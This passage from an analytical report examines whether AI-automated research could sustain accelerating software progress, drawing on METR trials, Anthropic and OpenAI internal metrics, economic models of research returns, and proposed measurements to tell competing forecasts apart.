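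| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of simulations. The rate at which AI gets more efficient accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the other five inputs together accounted for 24 percent. Progress never sustained itself when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of the range, but it did in 85 percent of simulations when growth was in the fastest fifth.

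The 49 percent is the share of simulations that meet both conditions when the inputs come from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Different ranges or weights would give a different share, and running more simulations would not correct for something missing from the model. The data also cover different periods, since staff growth is measured largely from late 2022 and the fall in running costs from April 2024 to November 2025.

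The model's most important omission is experiment compute. Its chips only run AI researchers, and testing an idea takes no compute. Suppose compute for experiments has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it. Counting its past growth as research effort lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, and holding it fixed from now on lowers them further to 0.27, which is below almost every value in the simulations. Tadepalli's result is therefore best read as a test of whether AI labour could sustain acceleration if compute for experiments were not a constraint.

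Other omissions could make the result too pessimistic. The model leaves out full automation, and it treats research taste better than any person's only as more efficient work on an existing task. The data on running costs would not show this improvement in taste.

Both conditions also concern the long run, and partial automation can speed up research considerably even if one of them fails. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour is limited mainly by the tasks left to people, so automating more tasks brings large gains at first. The shortage of AI labour becomes the main limit only later. An efficiency return below 1 would then stop the acceleration, though the acceleration may already have brought full automation much closer.

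### How long each round takes

A laboratory has to find a software improvement, train a new model with it and put that model to work before the improvement can benefit research. The law of motion leaves out this delay, which Ord calls the generation time. The doubling time is different because it also depends on how much each round improves the software. If every round takes three months, and successive rounds improve software 2-fold, 4-fold and 16-fold, the doubling time falls from three months to three weeks while the generation time stays the same.

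Growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds shrink towards zero, as described earlier, but Ord proves that this is not enough. The lengths of all the rounds must also add up to a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any limit. For example, if the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and continue to shrink towards zero. Ten rounds take almost three years and a hundred take just over five, but the total grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't finish by any date.

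Forethought argues that training time would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, as long as each training run could be somewhat shorter than the last. Shortening runs this way could make progress extremely fast, but it would not necessarily make growth infinite.

Software can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinitely good, even without delays. Suppose that its growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of its level, perhaps because AI researchers benefit slightly from having more colleagues. Software might then reach 2 times its original level after one period, 4 times after two, 16 times after three and 256 times after four, so the number of doublings itself doubles each period. The standard law of motion can't produce this pattern, because it allows only powers of the software level.

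For the same reason, Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but returns could change at higher levels of AI. Measurements are also rough, and the predicted outcome changes completely around r = 1, which is a serious problem for estimates as close to it as 0.96 and 1.07.

### Partial automation while training takes months

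Partial automation shortens only some stages of each round. Suppose a new model takes six months, three for research and three for training. AI that triples the speed of research cuts the round to four months. Even instant research would leave the three months of training, so the laboratory would have to train faster to shorten the round further.

A laboratory could shorten its training runs by giving up some capability. Forethought gives the example of a laboratory that makes training 30 times as efficient. It could cut the length of a run to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. The best balance would shift towards shorter runs as progress sped up, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Laboratories can also improve the tools and instructions around a model without retraining it. Ord notes that such rounds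 of improvement can take seconds, but expects their gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, replacing the most advanced method of making chips could take decades.

Long rounds weaken compounding only modestly during partial automation. In the earlier example, with r at 1.2 and AI supplying half of research output, suppose improvements take six months to reach the AI that does the research. Software progress then reaches about 1.4 times its old pace after one year instead of 1.5, and 1.8 times after two years instead of 2.0. It still levels off at 2.5 times the old pace, because AI that stays six months behind the latest software improves just as fast as that software.

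The delay matters much more once the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, because the delay then prevents growth from becoming infinite. Ord sketches a path on which AI first improves at the pace of human research. Growing automation then shortens each round, so progress accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress continues at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally slows as it nears its limits. On this path, most of the acceleration comes while AI is still taking over research. Full automation would bring a large further jump only if the last human tasks had been keeping the rounds long.

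## What has been measured of AI's effect on research speed

Researchers have tried to measure AI's effect on how long AI research tasks take, how much researchers produce and how quickly new models improve. The most careful experiments cover single tasks, and some of their results are already out of date. The figures for total AI progress are recent, but they come mostly from one company, which kept much of the evidence private.

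### Trials with and without AI

In the best-known trial, from early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR reports that AI slowed the developers down by about 20 percent on average, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

AI tools have improved enormously since then, and part of the slowdown came from the developers' inexperience with them. The trial is still useful because it found that developers produced more code with AI even as they worked more slowly. Ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it (a 95 percent confidence interval).

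METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers its results unreliable. The main reason is that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. For example, if half of a group of developers work three times as fast with AI and the other half work 10 percent faster, the whole group finishes its tasks 1.6 times as fast. If the first half stay away, the trial would measure a speedup of only 1.1 times. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long each task took.

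This trial gave the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier, which is probably too low. After talking to participants, METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The refusals are weak evidence of this too, because the developers in the first trial also thought well of tools that slowed them down.

### AI against human researchers

Laboratories also compare AI with people on fixed research problems. Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, while the code must still pass correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times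 as fast.

These multiples measure how much faster the code runs, not how much faster research goes. They also depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs would speed up far less. But in less than a year, on a problem with a clear score, AI went from achieving less than a person does in a day to achieving far more.

In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 combined hours, roughly ten times as many as the two people worked, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem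 and the scoring rule. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The evidence on research taste is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's choice was better than the researcher's. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' choices better only about 20 percent of the time. Always following the AI would therefore improve most of the researchers' bad decisions but spoil most of their good ones, so its advice is useful only if somebody can tell at the time which decisions are bad.

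These tests compare AI alone with people alone, so they don't measure how much AI speeds up researchers who use it. A laboratory might gain little from an AI that outperforms people in this comparison if its researchers rarely work on problems with a fixed score. A laboratory could still gain a lot from an AI that does worse than people but can complete the tedious half of every project.

### Estimates from the researchers themselves

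The simplest way to measure uplift in research labour is to ask researchers about it. METR (2026) surveyed engineers and researchers, asking separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. One would expect this gap if people use AI partly for work they would otherwise have skipped.

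Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Although this wording should exclude extra projects taken on because of AI, Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In April, Redwood Research's Greenblatt guessed that the real uplift in labour was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x from its internal models.

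| Who made the estimate | Period | Quantity | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey participants | March 2025, from memory | Value of work | 1.3 |
| METR's survey participants | March 2026 | Value of work | 2 |
| METR's survey participants | March 2027, forecast | Value of work | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's research staff | March 2026 | Output on existing projects | 4 |
| Greenblatt, about Anthropic | April 2026 | Research labour | 1.55 |
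| Anthropic's staff, informally | Autumn 2026 | Not precisely defined | 12 |

There are good reasons to discount the self-reports. Participants recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, around the time METR's trial found a slowdown, although the trial involved different people. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

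The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figures by the same factor would give 2.7 for March and 8 for the autumn, though the error may well have grown or shrunk since the trial. Misjudgment is a less plausible explanation for the rise from 4 to 12 than for either number, because the factor by which people overestimate their speed would have to have tripled within eight months. But the second figure comes from informal reports, and the people who volunteer them may be the ones who gain most.

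### Code, agents and unsupervised work

Laboratories can measure code output without relying on people's opinions. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code per person per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

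OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. Since 24 hours contain three eight-hour days, the August figure is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night. It does not measure how much research was produced.

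The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a great deal over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. Researchers also now ask one another for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is fairly good evidence that agents save researchers time on troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how much.

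Agents also need a lot of supervision. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the six months before it published these figures in September, more than half of the ones its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. Both companies used an AI to judge success, and the tasks changed as researchers became more ambitious, so the trends are only approximate.

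The figure that Chan and colleagues cite for the share of work AI does almost alone, 26 percent in August 2026, comes from a second Anthropic publication, by Favaro and Peter Wright. In METR's simple model, handing over 26 percent of the work to AI would multiply research labour by only 1/0.74, or 1.35. Any uplift much larger than that must come mainly from the other 74 percent, where people still work closely with AI. The figure therefore measures autonomy rather than uplift, and a laboratory could have a high uplift even if AI did little of the work almost alone, or the reverse.

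### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what the eightfold rise in code implies for research labour. Suppose researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and the value of their research is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Eight times the code, with the same amount of other work, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research labour.

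The uplift depends little on how easily code and other work substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If they substitute poorly, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If they substitute well, a smaller speed-up would be enough, because researchers would choose to spend more of their time coding.

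The same calculation limits how tightly other work can constrain coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double both by handing all the coding to AI, so they would have no use for eight times the code. At an elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to make coding about 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. This is evidence against the tightest bottlenecks within research labour, but not against a bottleneck in experiment compute. The argument would fail if the eightfold increase in lines contained no more than twice as much useful code.

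It is uncertain how much of the code is useful. AI seems to speed up routine code more than code for important experiments, and adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. If it wrote 1.83 times as many, the middle of the range from the 2025 trial, eight times the lines would amount to about 4.4 times the code. Together, the two corrections lower the uplift to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, although others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. With Greenblatt's constants, a labour uplift of 2.5 would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and total AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

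Some of the extra code also has little to do with research. METR's staff now make interactive diagrams of their projects, or redo an entire statistical analysis to check a single result. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on them, so the fixes did not save four years of research.

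Code can also pile up before anyone uses it. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and its staff have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. To make a discovery, someone has to have the idea, test it at a large enough scale and recognise that it worked. Faster coding shortens only part of that process. Karpathy's agent, for example, found 20 improvements but nothing he considered novel research.

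### Whether AI is improving faster

The scores of finished models avoid these problems, because they reflect everything that goes into AI progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing about 40 percent faster in October 2024.

AI can't have caused much of this acceleration, since coding agents barely existed at the time. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The pace of progress can therefore almost double when researchers find a productive new method, even with little help from AI, so a later doubling wouldn't by itself show that automated research was the cause.

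Time horizons also don't clearly show continuing acceleration. Anthropic reports that they now double about every four months, down from every seven months on the earlier trend. It illustrates this with three of its own models, which could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The time horizon rose 22-fold in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and eightfold in the second, doubling every four months. Three models from one company can't establish a trend, but these show no acceleration after early 2025.

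Measurement has also become difficult. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of its test. A contributor to the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the horizon for 50 percent success had diverged from the one for 80 percent success, after the two had always moved together. Some of the recent growth may therefore be noise. The investor service Webull reports that Anthropic became less confident in its August risk assessment because its most concrete tests of research tasks no longer captured improvements between models.

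### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on total AI progress comes from METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

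The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models, which would favour Anthropic's own figure.

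The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. With the internal models included, the faster pace appears to continue after the jump, and the estimate rises to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for a Haiku model. This matters because a sustained faster pace needs something to keep driving it, whereas a single jump would look like a one-time gain.

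Anthropic's own estimates moved in the same direction during the year. Its April system card for Mythos Preview said that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling the pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, its public risk report estimated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The central estimate there was just below twofold, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

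The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reads its findings as showing that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

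### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

More hardware is the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, and the only one that would make it irrelevant to automated research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

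A subtler explanation for faster progress hasn't been completely ruled out. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, argues that laboratories may be getting a temporary boost from expensive methods that they had hardly used before. Reinforcement learning is the clearest candidate. Suppose a laboratory's total training compute triples every year, and it starts by spending 1 percent of it on reinforcement learning. The compute it uses for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold a year for three years, reaching 37 percent of the total, without total compute growing any faster than before. That growth would then have to slow, because reinforcement learning can't use more than the total compute. Progress would speed up and then return to roughly its old pace.

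Popst adds that the acceleration in Epoch AI's index began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. This is a strong objection to using the 2024 change as evidence of automated research. It is a weaker objection to METR's result, whose baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes most of the early growth in reinforcement learning. METR also had access to Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training, which should have let it test the explanation directly.

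Outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR did publish its conclusion that none would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The 80 percent figure is therefore an informed judgement that nobody can yet reproduce, made by people who saw far more than anyone else outside the company.

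The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. AI could be improving twice as fast at problems with clear answers while its research taste, or its ability to handle an ambiguous project over several months, improves at the old rate. Since people still supply most of the judgement in AI research, the faster improvement on the index may overstate how quickly full automation is approaching.

### What the faster pace implies about research labour

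Working backward from these results gives an estimate of how much AI must be helping researchers. The table applies Greenblatt's constants to four values from METR's range, with 80 percent of the acceleration attributed to AI and depletion left out.

| Measured pace, relative to the baseline | Pace due to AI alone | Uplift in research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
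| 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.7 |

AI's effect on labour is much more uncertain than its effect on total progress. At the low end of the labour range, AI would help researchers only slightly, and at the high end they would do almost two months of work in a week.

Cotra's estimate is higher, at around 10. She reasons that doubling total progress requires software progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast. Labour has only about half the weight in software progress, she says, so the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to allow for depletion, since a laboratory needs more and more help to keep up a faster pace. In the law of motion, with λ and β at 1 and effort growing at 0.86 a year, keeping software progress at twice its old pace takes twice the research effort at first, 3.1 times after six months and 4.7 times after a year.

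Her figure is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report, which she finds surprising. The agreement is some evidence for both figures, since one comes from test scores and the other from people's impressions of their own work. But the same calculation would have turned the all-developer figure of 1.4 into a labour uplift of 2, which would have agreed quite well with Kwa's analysis of the code. Few forecasters had expected even the middle of this range. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

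## Which measurements would tell the views apart

A doubling of the pace of progress at one company fits all four views. It could be an early stage of compounding growth, a boost that will fade, or a jump from one unusually good model. It could also be the result of a much larger labour uplift limited by shortages of human work and experiment compute. Repeated measurements over a year or more could separate these explanations, but only if they cover more than uplift.

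### What each view predicts

According to the law of motion, the pace of software progress changes over time as follows:

growth of the pace = λ × growth of research effort − β × growth of software efficiency

On the softening view, the second term of this equation catches up with the first, while on the hastening view the first stays larger. If gains are one-time, AI adds to effort only briefly after each release. If there are bottlenecks, it hardly adds to effort at all.

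| View | Uplift | Pace of software progress | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | Rises | Rises, then settles back as each unit of effort achieves less | Doubling times that keep shortening |
| Hastening | Rises faster as software improves | Software doubling times keep shortening | A pace that settles back while uplift is still rising |
| One-time gains | Rises with each new model | Jumps at each release, then returns to the human pace | One model that keeps finding improvements in the same code at a steady cost |
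| Bottlenecks | Large on single tasks, small on whole projects | Changes little until AI can do the last human tasks | A large gain from extra labour with the same chips |

These predictions assume that hardware and staff keep growing at steady rates. If a company suddenly buys twice as many chips, faster progress would be consistent with every view. The first two rows can also both be partly right, as in the worked example with paths A and B. Measurements taken before full automation can show only whether depletion is strong enough to make a small jump likely, not directly how large the jump will be.

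People can also explain away results they did not expect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Someone who expected slow progress might point out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only needed better tools. The participants concluded that new data might not settle the dispute. Forecasters can reduce the problem by writing down in advance which results would change their minds, as in the last column of the table.

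### Why one uplift figure is not enough

Forecasters disagree about how much labour uplift is needed to double overall progress. The estimates given earlier were about 5 and 40, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about 8.

Even if everyone agreed on the conversion, a single measurement of uplift would not show how uplift will change. Suppose two laboratories have identical histories. People and chips alone would make their research effort grow at 0.86 a year, and λ and β are both 1. Over the past year, AI's uplift in research effort has risen steadily from 1 (no help) to 2. From today, uplift stays at 2 in the first laboratory and keeps doubling every year in the second.

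| | Uplift, first laboratory | Uplift, second laboratory | Pace, first | Pace, second | Software doubling time, first | Software doubling time, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 6.3 months | 6.3 months |
| In 6 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 7.5 months | 5.8 months |
| In 1 year | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 1.74 | 8.2 months | 5.5 months |

The pace is measured relative to what it would have been without AI. Every survey, trial and test before today would have given the same results in both laboratories. A year later, the first has lost most of its acceleration, while the second is still speeding up.

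After six months the two paces differ by a factor of only 1.3, which is no larger than the error in METR's estimate for Anthropic. After a year they differ by a factor of 1.5, which a careful study might detect. The second laboratory's doubling time would also level off at about 5.4 months. Doubling times keep shortening only if uplift grows faster and faster.

A third laboratory might report the same rise in labour uplift, from 2 to 4, but no change in pace because its researchers were waiting for experiments. A laboratory therefore has to track uplift together with its research inputs and software efficiency.

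The last of these is the input that matters most in Tadepalli's simulations. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting each year how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed score. They rate this as moderately to highly feasible, though accurate figures could require a company to train extra models it has no other use for. The measure also misses limits on performance, because the compute needed to reach 50 percent on a test could fall every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75 percent.

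Measured efficiency gains also depend on the size of the models. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. A laboratory that measured efficiency only on ever larger models would mix the effect of new ideas with the effect of new chips. Repeating the measurement at several fixed sizes would be better.

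Scores also lag behind uplift. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, points out that a rise in the index reflects the work that went into a model, not what the model will contribute to later research. To test the hastening view, researchers should compare the uplift from one model with the progress of the models it helped build.

### Repeated trials and whole projects

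The most direct way to track uplift is to run the same trial every six months, with the same kinds of task and the same rules for using AI. But each new trial needs new participants, whose skills may differ from the previous group's, and this difference may account for part of any change in measured uplift. The refusals that spoiled METR's second trial would also get worse as AI became more useful.

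Comparing a new model with an older one would avoid most refusals, because nobody would have to work without AI. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a similar trial, which would measure how much extra AI capability raises researchers' productivity. It could show whether the gain for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to their 15 percent threshold or to their rough estimate of 9 percent.

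Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a trial of those two models would have to distinguish a gain of 15 percent from one of 9 percent. A trial of two models five points apart would have to distinguish a doubling from a gain of 54 percent, which takes only about a twenty-fifth as many tasks. But a wider gap covers a longer period, and the return may have changed during it.

Trials of short tasks can't detect bottlenecks that appear only when somebody has to combine the results. To detect those, a laboratory could randomise AI access for whole projects. Stopping some teams from using AI for months would greatly slow their research, but the laboratory could instead give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a month or two before the rest. It could also vary the amount each team may spend on agents.

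A laboratory would struggle to find enough projects for a precise trial. Suppose it gives 20 projects the new model and 20 the old one, and a project's value typically differs from the median by a factor of about 2.7. If the projects with the new model produced twice as much, the 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio would run from 1.1 to 3.7. Teams also share code, so those without the new model would benefit from improvements made with it, and the trial would understate uplift. A month's head start may be too short to show any effect on research that takes a year.

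### Agents started from different code

If early gains are one-time, an agent's results should depend on who has already improved the code, as in the earlier two-tree comparison based on Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

To test this, researchers need two versions of a program that perform equally well, one improved only by people and the other partly by AI. They then give an AI agent and a person the same budget to improve each version. If the difficulty of further improvement depends only on how well the program already performs, as the softening view assumes, the agent should gain about as much from either version. If the agent can make only certain kinds of improvement, it should gain far less from the version AI helped improve, while the person should do equally well on both.

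Repeating the test with a newer model would show whether progress resumes where the older model stalled. If it resumes and then stalls again, progress is coming in one jump per model generation.

The choice of starting point affects the result even without earlier AI work. In the apple-picking model, an agent that starts from the original program makes rapid progress but stops well short of the human record. An agent that starts from a later version gains less at first but ends up with a better program. A company that wanted to impress investors could report the large gain from the original program, so studies should state the starting point.

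Finding suitable code is also difficult. Models may have memorized published improvements from their training data, as METR found, so private code is better. But Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so few important programs there can still be purely human work. Laboratories would have to record which parts AI wrote. Chan, Padarath and colleagues mention a labelling standard that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has proposed for this.

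### Varying labour and compute separately

Comparing companies can't easily show how far labour can replace experiments, because companies with more researchers usually have more chips too. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. If those with a tenth of the compute improved it almost as much, a shortage of experiments would be unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion.

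Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well as compute, but acknowledge that this is expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers might not be precise enough. The table shows how much research effort rises with extra labour, under the same assumptions as the earlier table of elasticities.

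| Elasticity between labour and compute | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Elasticities of 1 and 0.5 have very different long-run effects, but doubling labour multiplies output by 1.41 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, and few managers could estimate output accurately enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase would separate them clearly. A laboratory could test this by giving a team ten times the budget for agents, since it could not easily give the team ten times as many people.

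If the agents then achieved little, the cause might be a shortage of experiments or the agents' inability to do some necessary task. Giving some of the same teams more compute for experiments as well would help distinguish the two. The extra compute would increase progress sharply if experiments were the constraint, and much less if the agents couldn't do the task.

Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, laboratories can learn a lot from cheap experiments. But only a few companies can afford the frontier-sized training runs needed to test methods at the largest scale. A third set of experiments would hold training methods fixed and vary the data. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most software progress came from better data. They don't expect experiments to settle the whole debate.

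One reader of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. That could help forecasters predict when humans will stop being a bottleneck, but it would not show how much they slow progress until then.

### Measuring the whole loop

Researchers could also measure the three responses that Cunningham and colleagues multiply to find the strength of the feedback loop. The response of AI capabilities to software efficiency has been measured best of the three.

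Each doubling of effective compute has raised the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15 percent, those 4.5 points double it. With returns to research of 1, twice the effort is exactly enough to produce the next doubling of software efficiency. If each point raises effort by only 9 percent, effort grows about 1.5-fold per doubling of compute, and progress can't keep accelerating without more people or chips.

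The 15 percent threshold depends on figures that companies don't publish. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the growth of research effort from people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by spending. They found no data on spending for the last input, and assumed that effort and software efficiency both triple each year.

That may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose this compute makes up 5 percent of research spending and keeps growing at that rate, while the other inputs triple each year. Research effort then grows at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. If software efficiency still only triples, the returns fall from 1 to 0.73 and the threshold rises from 15 to 21 percent. The method also assumes steady growth, so it is less reliable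 if progress is already accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies above all to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances. Measuring AI's direct contribution would help to test the one-time view. Globaia, summarising METR's work at Anthropic, reports that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

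### Who can see the data

Outsiders can run trials with independent developers and test agents on public code, but companies hold most of the evidence on spending, whole projects and unreleased models. Some have voluntarily published part of it. OpenAI said it released its September figures because the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside laboratories, and Anthropic published previously unreported data in June.

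Voluntary releases let companies choose what to measure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", judged by its own metrics. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's charts of its agents' success rates leave out uncertain outcomes. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it. As Tadepalli points out, the company published only the totals. With the ratings for each category, outsiders could check whether automation was spreading across all of research or stalling at the same few tasks.

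Toner and colleagues recommend three groups of indicators.

| Group | Especially valuable | Also useful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI abilities | Long tasks; messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the job | | Do not measure research automation directly |
| Tests of AI research skills | | Engineering; running experiments; generating ideas; strategy and leadership | Differ from real work |
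| Signs inside companies | Pace of research progress; size and difficulty of tasks given to AI; researchers' impressions | Spending; hiring; new kinds of human task; gap between internal and public models | May appear late and reveal trade secrets |

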